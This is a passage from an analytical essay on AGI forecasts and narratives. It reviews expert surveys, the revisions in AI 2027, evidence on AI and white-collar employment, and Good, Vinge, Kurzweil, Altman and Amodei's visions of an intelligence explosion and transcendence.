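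The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about the method for reaching AGI instead of the date. For its panel's March 2025 report on the future of AI research, 475 people, most of them academics, answered a questionnaire. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. A respondent could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect the missing ideas within five years, so the result does not show that AGI is far away, though sceptics often quote it as if it did. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were only months old, and people would disagree about whether they were scaling or a new idea.

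In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a panel of more than 300 experts in AI, economics and policy. It described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 rather than defining AGI, which avoids quarrels over the word. On average the experts gave a 23% chance to the fastest scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in weeks or days. They gave 28% to the slowest, in which AI is a useful assistant. A typical expert therefore considers rapid progress a serious possibility but does not expect it.

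### What insiders can add

Insiders know about models months before release and know what the next training run will cost. In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had met the goal it announced the previous autumn of having an automated "research intern" by that month (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks when working unaided. This is consistent with the definition, which allows human direction and sets no success rate. But an outsider who read only the definition would have overestimated the agents.

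Insiders can also generalize too readily from their own company. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By that autumn the prediction had not come true for programming as a whole, though Amodei said it had at Anthropic.

The obvious remedy is to let independent evaluators see the evidence, as METR did when it estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR published its main conclusions freely and listed what was missing. Trusting METR's judgement is better than trusting the company alone, but readers cannot see the redacted material, and METR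 itself thought much of it was open to several interpretations.

### The record of optimists and sceptics

Some predictions about thinking machines are old enough to check. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1970 Life magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. Sceptics have made equally confident predictions about what machines would not do.

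| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | Wrong |
| Minsky, as quoted in 1970 | Average human intelligence by 1973–78 | Wrong |
| AI researchers, 2016 survey | AI writes a good high-school essay by about 2026 | Too slow: LLMs did it by 2023 |
| Elon Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people within five years | Wrong |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | No text-trained model will learn that an object moves with the table it stands on | Wrong within about a year |
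| Bryan Caplan, January 2023 | No AI will reliably get As in his economics exams before 2029 | GPT-4 got an A in March 2023 |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Wrong on any usual reading |

Gary Marcus, a critic of LLMs, offered Musk a million-dollar bet against that last prediction in April 2024. Musk did not accept, and would have lost. Marcus's own record is harder to judge. In March 2022 he published an essay arguing that deep learning, the method behind LLMs, was "hitting a wall". LLMs improved enormously over the next four years, but he had not specified how anyone would recognise the wall, so he can still say that some form of it remains. He found the same fault in Jensen Huang's announcement of AGI.

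Optimists tend to predict that a broad ability will arrive sooner than it does. Sceptics often predict that LLMs will fail at a narrow task because it requires understanding they lack, and then a new model does it. The sceptics' errors are good evidence that people underestimate what training on text can achieve, but they do not show that the optimists' dates are right.

In a more systematic study in 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made from 1950 onwards. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that expert judgement is best where people get quick feedback on similar cases. Weather forecasters can check their predictions the next day, but AGI forecasters cannot.

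Their study is a reason to distrust anyone's confidence in a date, but it is little evidence of when AGI will come. Forecasters could be wrong for sixty years and then be right. Many recent forecasts also break the old pattern, because they rely on measurements that Simon did not have and give dates only one to five years away, so they should be proved right or wrong fairly soon.

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) have been unusually open to such checking. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario's numerical predictions with events and found progress at about 65% of the pace they had forecast, later raised to about 75%. They have also revised their dates in both directions:

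| Published | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (all the authors) |

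An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so useful for research that the company would rather keep it than have the world's best human researchers without it. In their April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the earlier date for an automated coder mainly to faster growth in METR's horizon. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Opus 4.6, and cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

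The November change was more abrupt. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, unless people deliberately slow development down. To their credit, they say their model failed and try to find out why. But their biggest reason for the new date was METR's report. The public cannot read the report's best evidence, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

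Progress has sometimes been slower than expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good reasons to think horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. They did not, and he concluded that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

### Fisher and Severini on how technology changes

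Forecasters with the same data often disagree. Fisher and Severini think the dispute is largely about how technology and history work, and that technical knowledge of AI cannot settle it. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, from "skeptics". Each side must take a position on three questions that they consider beyond scientific proof: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether anyone could recognise it, how far ahead one can sensibly forecast, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially.

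Extrapolating from past trends has misled forecasters before. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal extraction as his model for progress in general, and expected the rate of progress to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off in an S-curve, but argues that a steeper one always follows, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, thinks that progress as a whole is also an S-curve. But in 2005 Modis used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at around 72%, and in the United States it has reached about 92%.

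Fisher and Severini have some mathematical support. Early on, an S-curve is nearly the same as an exponential. When a standard S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it started out following. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect a difference that small, so forecasters cannot tell from years of steady doubling how far away the ceiling is. They need some other reason to expect either many more doublings or a halt soon. Fisher and Severini cite one reason for a halt from economists, who estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years as easy discoveries run out.

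One test of their argument is whether evidence changes people's minds. If the dispute were mostly philosophical, measurements would make little difference. In fact, AI researchers moved their median forecast by 13 years after ChatGPT, and the forecasts behind *AI 2027* changed several times in under two years. But in November 2026 Lifland and his colleagues concluded that an intelligence explosion was likely in 2027, and eleven days later Naam used data from the same season to conclude that such forecasts were badly wrong. They weighed benchmarks, company records and METR's redacted report differently, and how much weight each deserves is partly a matter of prior belief.

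Fisher and Severini are most convincing about forecasts that reach decades ahead. They go too far when they require anyone who thinks AGI is near to show that technology will keep growing exponentially. A work-month horizon is only 2.6 doublings away, and an S-curve would also reach it if its ceiling were high enough. People who define AGI by what a system can do, as OpenAI's charter does, also don't need a theory of non-biological intelligence to claim that it is near. Much of the disagreement about the next two or three years depends on whether the horizon on messy work will grow as fast as the horizon on checkable tasks. Companies can measure that, and Naam wants Anthropic to publish the kind of internal figures that OpenAI already publishes.

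## The displacement narrative: AGI will take people's work

Agents that handled messy work as well as tidy tasks would compete with almost everyone who works at a desk. According to the displacement narrative, the agents will win and most people will end up without paid work. As an argument it has four premises:

1. AI will be able to do most of the tasks that people do for pay.
2. Firms will use it instead of people.
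3. New kinds of work will not make up for the lost jobs.
4. The change will come faster than workers, firms and governments can adjust.

Some versions of this narrative don't need all four. If new work never makes up for the loss, people stay jobless however slowly the change comes. If new work appears, but years late, the speed of the change is enough to cause a long period of mass unemployment. Speakers often shift between predicting a permanent end of work and predicting a painful decade, which would call for quite different remedies.

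OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so anyone who accepts that definition has already accepted the first premise of the displacement narrative, that AGI will be able to do most jobs. Under this definition, saying that AGI is two years away and that it will be able to do most jobs makes only one prediction, though a listener may hear two. The only doubt is whether such a system will arrive on time.

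The charter's definition does not establish the other premises. For example, it does not mention price, and no firm will replace a clerk with a system that does the job slightly better at ten times the cost. Under definitions that compare AI with a well-educated adult, AGI might not even be able to do most jobs, since a well-educated adult cannot do most jobs without training.

### The alarms of 1964 and 2013

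On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American academics, writers and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum making much the same argument. They expected "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, to bring almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1961, and unemployment had been at least 5.5% throughout the decade. By their count, private industry's own efforts had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added from 1957 to 1962. They expected no significant private-sector job creation in the coming years, and asked the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

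The Ad Hoc Committee knew the standard reply from economists, that unemployment was caused by too little spending, which the government could increase. It answered that demand had proved impossible to increase fast enough. Within two years, after a large tax cut and as the Vietnam War grew, American unemployment was below 4%, and private employers went on to hire millions of people. The economists were right about that decade, although the committee had also said that military spending was helping to sustain employment.

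The next famous alarm came from Oxford, where Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. They judged a small number of occupations by hand, then used a statistical program to extend those judgements to the rest. They concluded that about 47% of American employment was at risk. They meant that automation would be technically possible at some unspecified time, perhaps within a decade or two, but many people repeated the figure as a forecast of job losses. The figure has done badly as a forecast, but it is harder to refute as an estimate of what is possible. Melanie Arntz and colleagues, however, got only about 9% when they looked at what individual workers do instead of at whole occupations. Many bookkeepers, for example, also spend time talking to clients.

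Frey and Osborne thought low-paid workers with little education were most at risk. Ten years later, researchers studying LLMs found that better-paid jobs were generally more exposed. This reversal is a reason to be wary of any list of occupations predicted to disappear.

### Amodei's forecast and the economists who reject it

The best-known recent version came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In May 2025 he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported. He described one possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and a fifth of people have no job. He also suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model to redistribute.

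The forecast's two parts, the loss of half of entry-level office jobs and an unemployment rate of 10% to 20%, are hard to reconcile. The American labour force has about 170 million people, and 4.2% of them were unemployed in June 2026. A rate of 10% would put roughly 10 million more people out of work, and a rate of 20% about 27 million more. One labour economist calls finance, information, and professional and business services the white-collar core of the economy. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), these sectors have about a fifth of American jobs, or some 32 million across all levels of seniority. Even counting office workers in other sectors, half of the entry-level jobs would be far fewer than 27 million. Unemployment of 20% would require losses far beyond junior office staff, or a slump in which people without wages stop spending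 and others lose their jobs as a result.

Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could create a lasting underclass. In May, at an Anthropic event on financial services, he sounded more hopeful. He argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him as changing the narrative. By June he was saying that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and he called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. His original forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still come true, though the first of its five years passed without any such rise in unemployment.

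Other executives have made similar predictions. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. In June Andy Jassy told Amazon's staff that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years, and soon afterwards Jim Farley of Ford predicted that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Jassy's prediction is the most modest and probably the best informed, because it concerns a workforce he controls. Also in June, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei had said on the subject.

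One of the clearest rebuttals came from Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, sets McCrory's evidence against Amodei's warnings. There were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and the share of people of prime working age who had jobs was near its highest in decades. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's model, than among other workers. McCrory added, "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", or at least not because of AI.

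McCrory attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. Every job in the US government's database of occupations includes tasks that Claude does not handle, and people who know a field well get better results from Claude and recover more easily from its mistakes. But he concedes that standard economic models allow for much more drastic effects if AI begins to automate innovation. His disagreement with Amodei is mainly about the next few years.

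### What task exposure measures

Much of this debate relies on estimates of exposure, and the most widely used come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The title plays on two meanings of "GPT". LLMs such as GPT-4 are generative pre-trained transformers, and the paper argues that they are also general-purpose technologies, the economists' term for inventions like the steam engine that spread through a whole economy.

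Eloundou and colleagues used the same government database, which splits 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. They counted a task as directly exposed if an LLM would let a person finish it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. If saving that much time would require extra software built around the LLM, they put the task in a separate category. People familiar with OpenAI's models rated the tasks, and GPT-4 rated them separately.

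Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed, six would need extra software, and two are not exposed at all. Its exposure is 20% if the six are not counted, 50% if each counts as half, and 80% if they count in full. The paper's headline figures use the middle method, by which about 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. According to the human raters, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to an LLM alone, but up to 49% did when tasks needing extra software counted in full. Most of that software did not exist in 2023, but developers have since built a good deal of it, so the higher figures probably describe the tools of 2026 better.

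None of these numbers counts the jobs at risk. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one. A doctor who uses AI to write notes in half the time and sees more patients has an exposed job, and so does a copywriter who loses clients to AI. The threshold also matters, because a worker who spends half their time on exposed tasks saves a quarter of the working week if AI exactly halves the time those tasks take.

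The ratings are also rather rough. Most of the human raters did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. The database lists "execute sales or other financial transactions" both for online merchants, who do it on a computer, and for casino cashiers, who hand over money in person. Barbers were rated as fairly exposed, which Eloundou and colleagues found curious. They also admit a more serious problem, that a job may not be the sum of its listed tasks. If competent work depends on skills that nobody has written down, the method misses them.

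The same exposure estimates can support a forecast of very small gains. The economist Daron Acemoglu started from the finding that about 20% of work was exposed, and assumed that about 23% of that work, or 4.6% of all work, would be profitable to automate within ten years. With an average cost saving of about 14%, productivity would rise over the decade by 0.046 × 0.14, or roughly 0.65%. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compare this forecast with Amodei's to show how widely informed people disagree. Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but his inputs describe the AI of 2023. His forecast assumes no AGI, since an AI that met the charter's definition would raise all of these percentages.

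### Would firms cut staff or sell more?

In Amodei's scenario, business leaders notice the savings from replacing workers with AI almost overnight. They stop advertising new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace those who remain. By May 2025, Axios had talked to scores of chief executives and reported that all of them were working out when AI could take over from people. Axios was also asking its own managers to explain why AI could not do a job before it would approve hiring for it.

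Plans of this kind can go wrong, and headcount is growing faster at AI-heavy companies than at those least exposed to AI, according to figures from the consultancy PwC reported by Fortune (2026). The entry-level share of the new posts appears to be falling, however. The faster growth is evidence, though not very strong, that AI does not simply mean fewer workers. Growing firms may have more money to spend on AI, and a firm that adopts it early may grow by taking customers from rivals, who then cut staff.

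Simple arithmetic shows what employment depends on. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and AI takes over half of their task time. Each unit of output now needs half as much human work, so the firm could produce what it did before with 50 people. To keep all 100 busy it has to produce twice as much. More generally:

workers afterwards = workers before × (1 − a) × g

If AI takes over a share a of task time, employment stays the same when g, the ratio of new output to old, equals 1/(1 − a).

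| Share of task time AI takes over | Workers needed if output is unchanged | If output doubles | If output grows tenfold | Growth needed to keep all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 150 | 750 | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 500 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 100 | 10 times |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No amount is enough |

Whether output doubles depends on the buyers. If wages were the firm's only cost and it passed on the whole saving, its price would halve. Selling twice as much at half the price brings in the same revenue, so employment holds only if customers spend at least as much in total as before. That is plausible for software, since most companies want many more programs than they can afford, but not for tax returns, since a household needs only one a year at any price.

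Amodei's hopeful remarks of May 2026 correspond to the row for 90%. He invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people who learn to use a resource more efficiently may end up using more of it, as happened with coal in nineteenth-century Britain. The effect is real, but here customers would have to buy ten times as much. The effect also takes time, as Lichtenberg points out, and Amodei has repeatedly said that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind.

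The white-collar core of the American economy produces more than 40% of GDP. Over the three years to early 2026, its output kept growing while its employment fell to 1.9% below its peak. Output must therefore have grown too slowly to offset a fall in the amount of human work needed per unit. AI may be one cause, but so may older software, offshoring, or companies cutting staff after overhiring in 2021.

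The last row of the table is the relevant one for AGI. Enough growth can in principle keep everyone employed as long as people do some part of the work, but no amount of growth can do so once AI does all of it. Experience with tools that automate a quarter or half of a job is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a system that could do the whole job.

### New jobs, and whether AI would take those too

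Jobs have always disappeared, and new ones have replaced them. Sam Altman often cites the lamplighter, who he says would find today's prosperity unimaginable. There are already small signs of new work around chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in late 2024, and about 8% of chatbot users said the tools had led them to take on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. The figure was about 17% where employers actively promoted chatbots.

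Believers reply that this time machines will take the new jobs too. People displaced by a loom or a spreadsheet could move to work that the machine could not do. A system that outperforms people at most valuable work, and learns new tasks as fast as they do, would usually take the new jobs before people could. This is the best reason to think that the failed alarms of 1964 and 2013 do not prove the current one wrong, since both concerned machines with obvious gaps in what they could do. But the argument assumes that the system keeps learning, and the agents of 2026 do not keep learning on the job.

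Economists use the idea of comparative advantage to argue that people could still have useful work even if a machine were better at everything. Imagine an AI system that can write ten reports or four lesson plans in an hour, and a person who can write one report or two lesson plans. The system is faster at both, but it could write two and a half reports in the time it spends on one lesson plan, while the person could write only half a report. As long as the system's time is limited, more gets done if it writes reports and the person writes lesson plans.

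So the argument from comparative advantage is a good answer to the claim that no work will be left, but a poor answer to the fear that people will be unable to live on that work. In the example, the two lesson plans a person writes in an hour would take the system half an hour. If an hour of the system's time costs $4, nobody will pay the person more than $2 an hour, and that ceiling drops as computing gets cheaper.

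People would keep an advantage in work where the buyer wants a human, as many do in a carer or a priest. Governments can also create work that markets do not. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to pay for jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments because workers who can choose between several jobs can demand better pay and conditions. His plan would need a large and lasting political commitment, but it means a shortage of new work is partly a matter of policy.

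A separate worry is how quickly workers will have to change occupations. The consultancy McKinsey expects that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Even so, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to find a different kind of job. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.1 million people a year, which is small compared with the roughly 5 million people American employers hire every month.

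The harder problem is matching people to jobs. Ramírez and colleagues found that only about one in seven of these workers could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A clerk who has to become a nurse needs years of training, whatever the national job totals are. If the change took two years instead of ten, many would still be in training when their savings ran out. Ramírez and colleagues also expect more than 70% of the decline to fall on workers in the lower two-fifths of the pay scale, in office support, retail and transport. That forecast is closer to Frey and Osborne's than to Amodei's.

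Firms rarely reorganise in two years. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a general-purpose technology yields benefits only after businesses have invented new procedures for using it, which is slow and expensive. However, workers have adopted chatbots faster than any earlier technology, and an agent that could redesign a firm's procedures itself would remove part of the delay in reorganising.

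### Young workers in American payroll data

The strongest evidence that AI may already be taking people's work concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI, partly with the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and tracked employment by age group from the release of ChatGPT onwards. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* reported a 13% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. That figure accounts for events that affect a whole firm, so if a company loses a big customer and cuts every department equally, the cut does not count as an effect of exposure.

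*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August 2026 update with data up to June, puts the gap at 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Both figures come from a simpler measure than the 13%, so readers should not compare them directly with it. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026 in the more exposed occupations and about 110 in the less exposed ones. The first figure is 19% lower than the second. About half of the gap comes from the growth in less exposed occupations. Most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, so the 19% does not mean that one in five young workers lost their job.

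Several details are consistent with AI being the cause. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where AI mostly assists workers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young people's losses were also mainly in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which is what LLMs learn best, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on knowledge acquired through practice. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

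Other details fit the displacement narrative less well. The gap shrinks once the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the effect is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call the patterns descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. Their first finding is that there is no economy-wide displacement.

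This can be reconciled with McCrory's result. Official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in. A graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer, so unemployment in exposed occupations can stay flat even as they become harder to enter. McCrory accepts that hiring of young people in exposed roles has softened. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to a brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, which describes AI as a possible part of the reason.

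### Denmark, where researchers know which firms use AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, but not whether a given employer uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard could find this out because Statistics Denmark can send a survey to any citizen's digital mailbox and link the answers to official records of pay and hours. In late 2024 they got replies from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that included software developers, accountants, journalists, customer support staff and teachers.

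The researchers then compared changes in earnings and hours between people who use chatbots and similar people who don't. If both groups' earnings rose by 5% after ChatGPT's release, for example, the estimated effect would be zero. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were both close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% two years after the release. This was also true for people who use chatbots every day and for those who say they save a lot of time. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks.

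Employment has also declined among young Danes in occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States. But the decline was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If chatbots were replacing junior staff, firms that had adopted them should have hired fewer juniors than other firms. This is the most direct evidence against AI as the cause of the American decline, at least in its early stages.

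Its records stop in December 2024, before agents were very useful, whereas most of the concern in 2026 is about agents. Its comparison would also miss anything that affected both groups of firms alike. An employer who expects AI to do a job within a year or two may leave the post empty without having adopted AI, as Axios described executives doing in 2025. In that case, the belief that AGI is near could reduce hiring before AI can do the work. Neither the Danish nor the American study tests this.

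### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest estimate in the debate is a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs. It comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs, but there are about 31.9 million. Irwin and Brown write that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report found that most of the missing workers had never been hired, which agrees with the payroll data.

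The shortfall depends on the trend line. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) gives average growth of 49,000 jobs a month for these sectors in the decade up to April 2023. At that pace, they would have added about 2 million jobs by autumn 2026. They lost 700,000 instead, so the shortfall is about 2.7 million. A trend line that started from a more normal level than the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 would give a smaller shortfall. The sectors are also an imperfect stand-in for office work, because they include cleaners and security guards who work for contractors but leave out hospital administrators.

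A gap between a trend and what actually happened doesn't show what caused it. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors. Employment began to fall in the spring of 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4's release, when very few firms could have replaced anyone with it. AI is therefore unlikely to explain the start of the decline, though it could explain more of what came later. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed.

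All of these data concern chatbots and early agents, which people direct and check. They help show how employers respond to a tool that does part of a job, which so far seems to be by hiring fewer beginners. They cannot show whether AI will be able to do most work or whether new jobs would then go to people. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against mass displacement by a future AGI, and the young workers' gap is equally weak evidence for it.

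The age pattern is worth watching. Experienced workers have been safe so far, apparently because they know things nobody has written down. A system that could learn a job by doing it, as several definitions of AGI require, would begin to weaken that protection, and the gap should then spread to older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their figures every month, so the change would appear fairly quickly.

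## The transcendence narrative: AGI will lift human limits

In May 2025, Dario Amodei described a future that combines the job loss and transcendence narratives, with a fifth of people out of work and cancer cured. A machine that could do anyone's job could also do scientific research. If it did research much faster than people do, it might end many diseases, scarcity and perhaps even death from old age.

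### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea dates from 1965, when Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before 2000.

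Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the event its best-known name, the Singularity, at a NASA symposium in 1993. He described it as a point beyond which the old ways of predicting the future stop working. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not passed. He also listed human extinction among the possible results.

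Ray Kurzweil turned the Singularity into a promise. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045. People would keep up with the machines by merging with them, helped by tiny robots that would connect their brains to computers. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He also expected the most health-conscious people to reach "longevity escape velocity" by about 2030. From then on, medicine would add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passed, so they might die in an accident but not of old age. Kurzweil's 2029 date looked wild in 2005, but several forecasts made in 2026 give earlier dates.

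### The essays by Altman and Amodei

In *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. He imagined that everyone would have a personal team of AI experts and every child would have an AI tutor. He also imagined that people would eventually fix the climate, found a colony in space and discover all of physics.

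Nine months later, Altman (2025) was more definite, declaring in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He expected systems that find new insights in 2026, perhaps robots that do useful tasks in the real world in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. The forecast for 2026 has come true, at least in mathematics. Altman called the change gentle because people get used to each wonder before the next arrives, and he thought they would still love their families and swim in lakes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that the process goes badly by default, and accused Altman of reassuring readers about it.

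The most detailed version came from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. He did not argue for a date. He assumed that powerful AI would arrive reasonably soon and asked what the following five to ten years might bring. By powerful AI he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guessed that it could bring:

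- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- a fall of 95% or more in both cancer cases and cancer deaths
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease
- cures for most mental illness
- a human lifespan of about 150 years

Amodei rejected the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, because experiments take time and intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also thought that copying a human mind into software, a common hope among Kurzweil's readers, would probably take more than ten years even with powerful AI.

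### The argument and its first step

Put together, the case for transcendence has four premises:

1. AGI will be able to do AI research.
2. An intelligence explosion will follow.
3. Progress against disease, scarcity and ageing is slow mainly because intelligence is scarce.
4. The gains will reach everyone.

Amodei needs the explosion less than Good did. Millions of tireless biologists would speed up medicine even if they never built a cleverer successor.

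If AGI matches people at most or all mental tasks, it can presumably do AI research, so the first premise is close to true by definition. Today's systems can do a good deal of the programming that this research requires. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but adds that no system can yet design and develop its own successor. Research also takes judgement about what is worth trying, and the useless evaluations that models designed for METR suggest that they still lack some of it.

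### Does an explosion follow?

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion, but that depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose that AI systems take 12 months to double their own ability. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24. Within two years, ability would reach whatever level physical limits allow. If every doubling takes 12 months, ability grows exponentially at a constant rate. If each doubling takes longer than the last because the easy ideas have gone, progress slows even though machines are doing the research.

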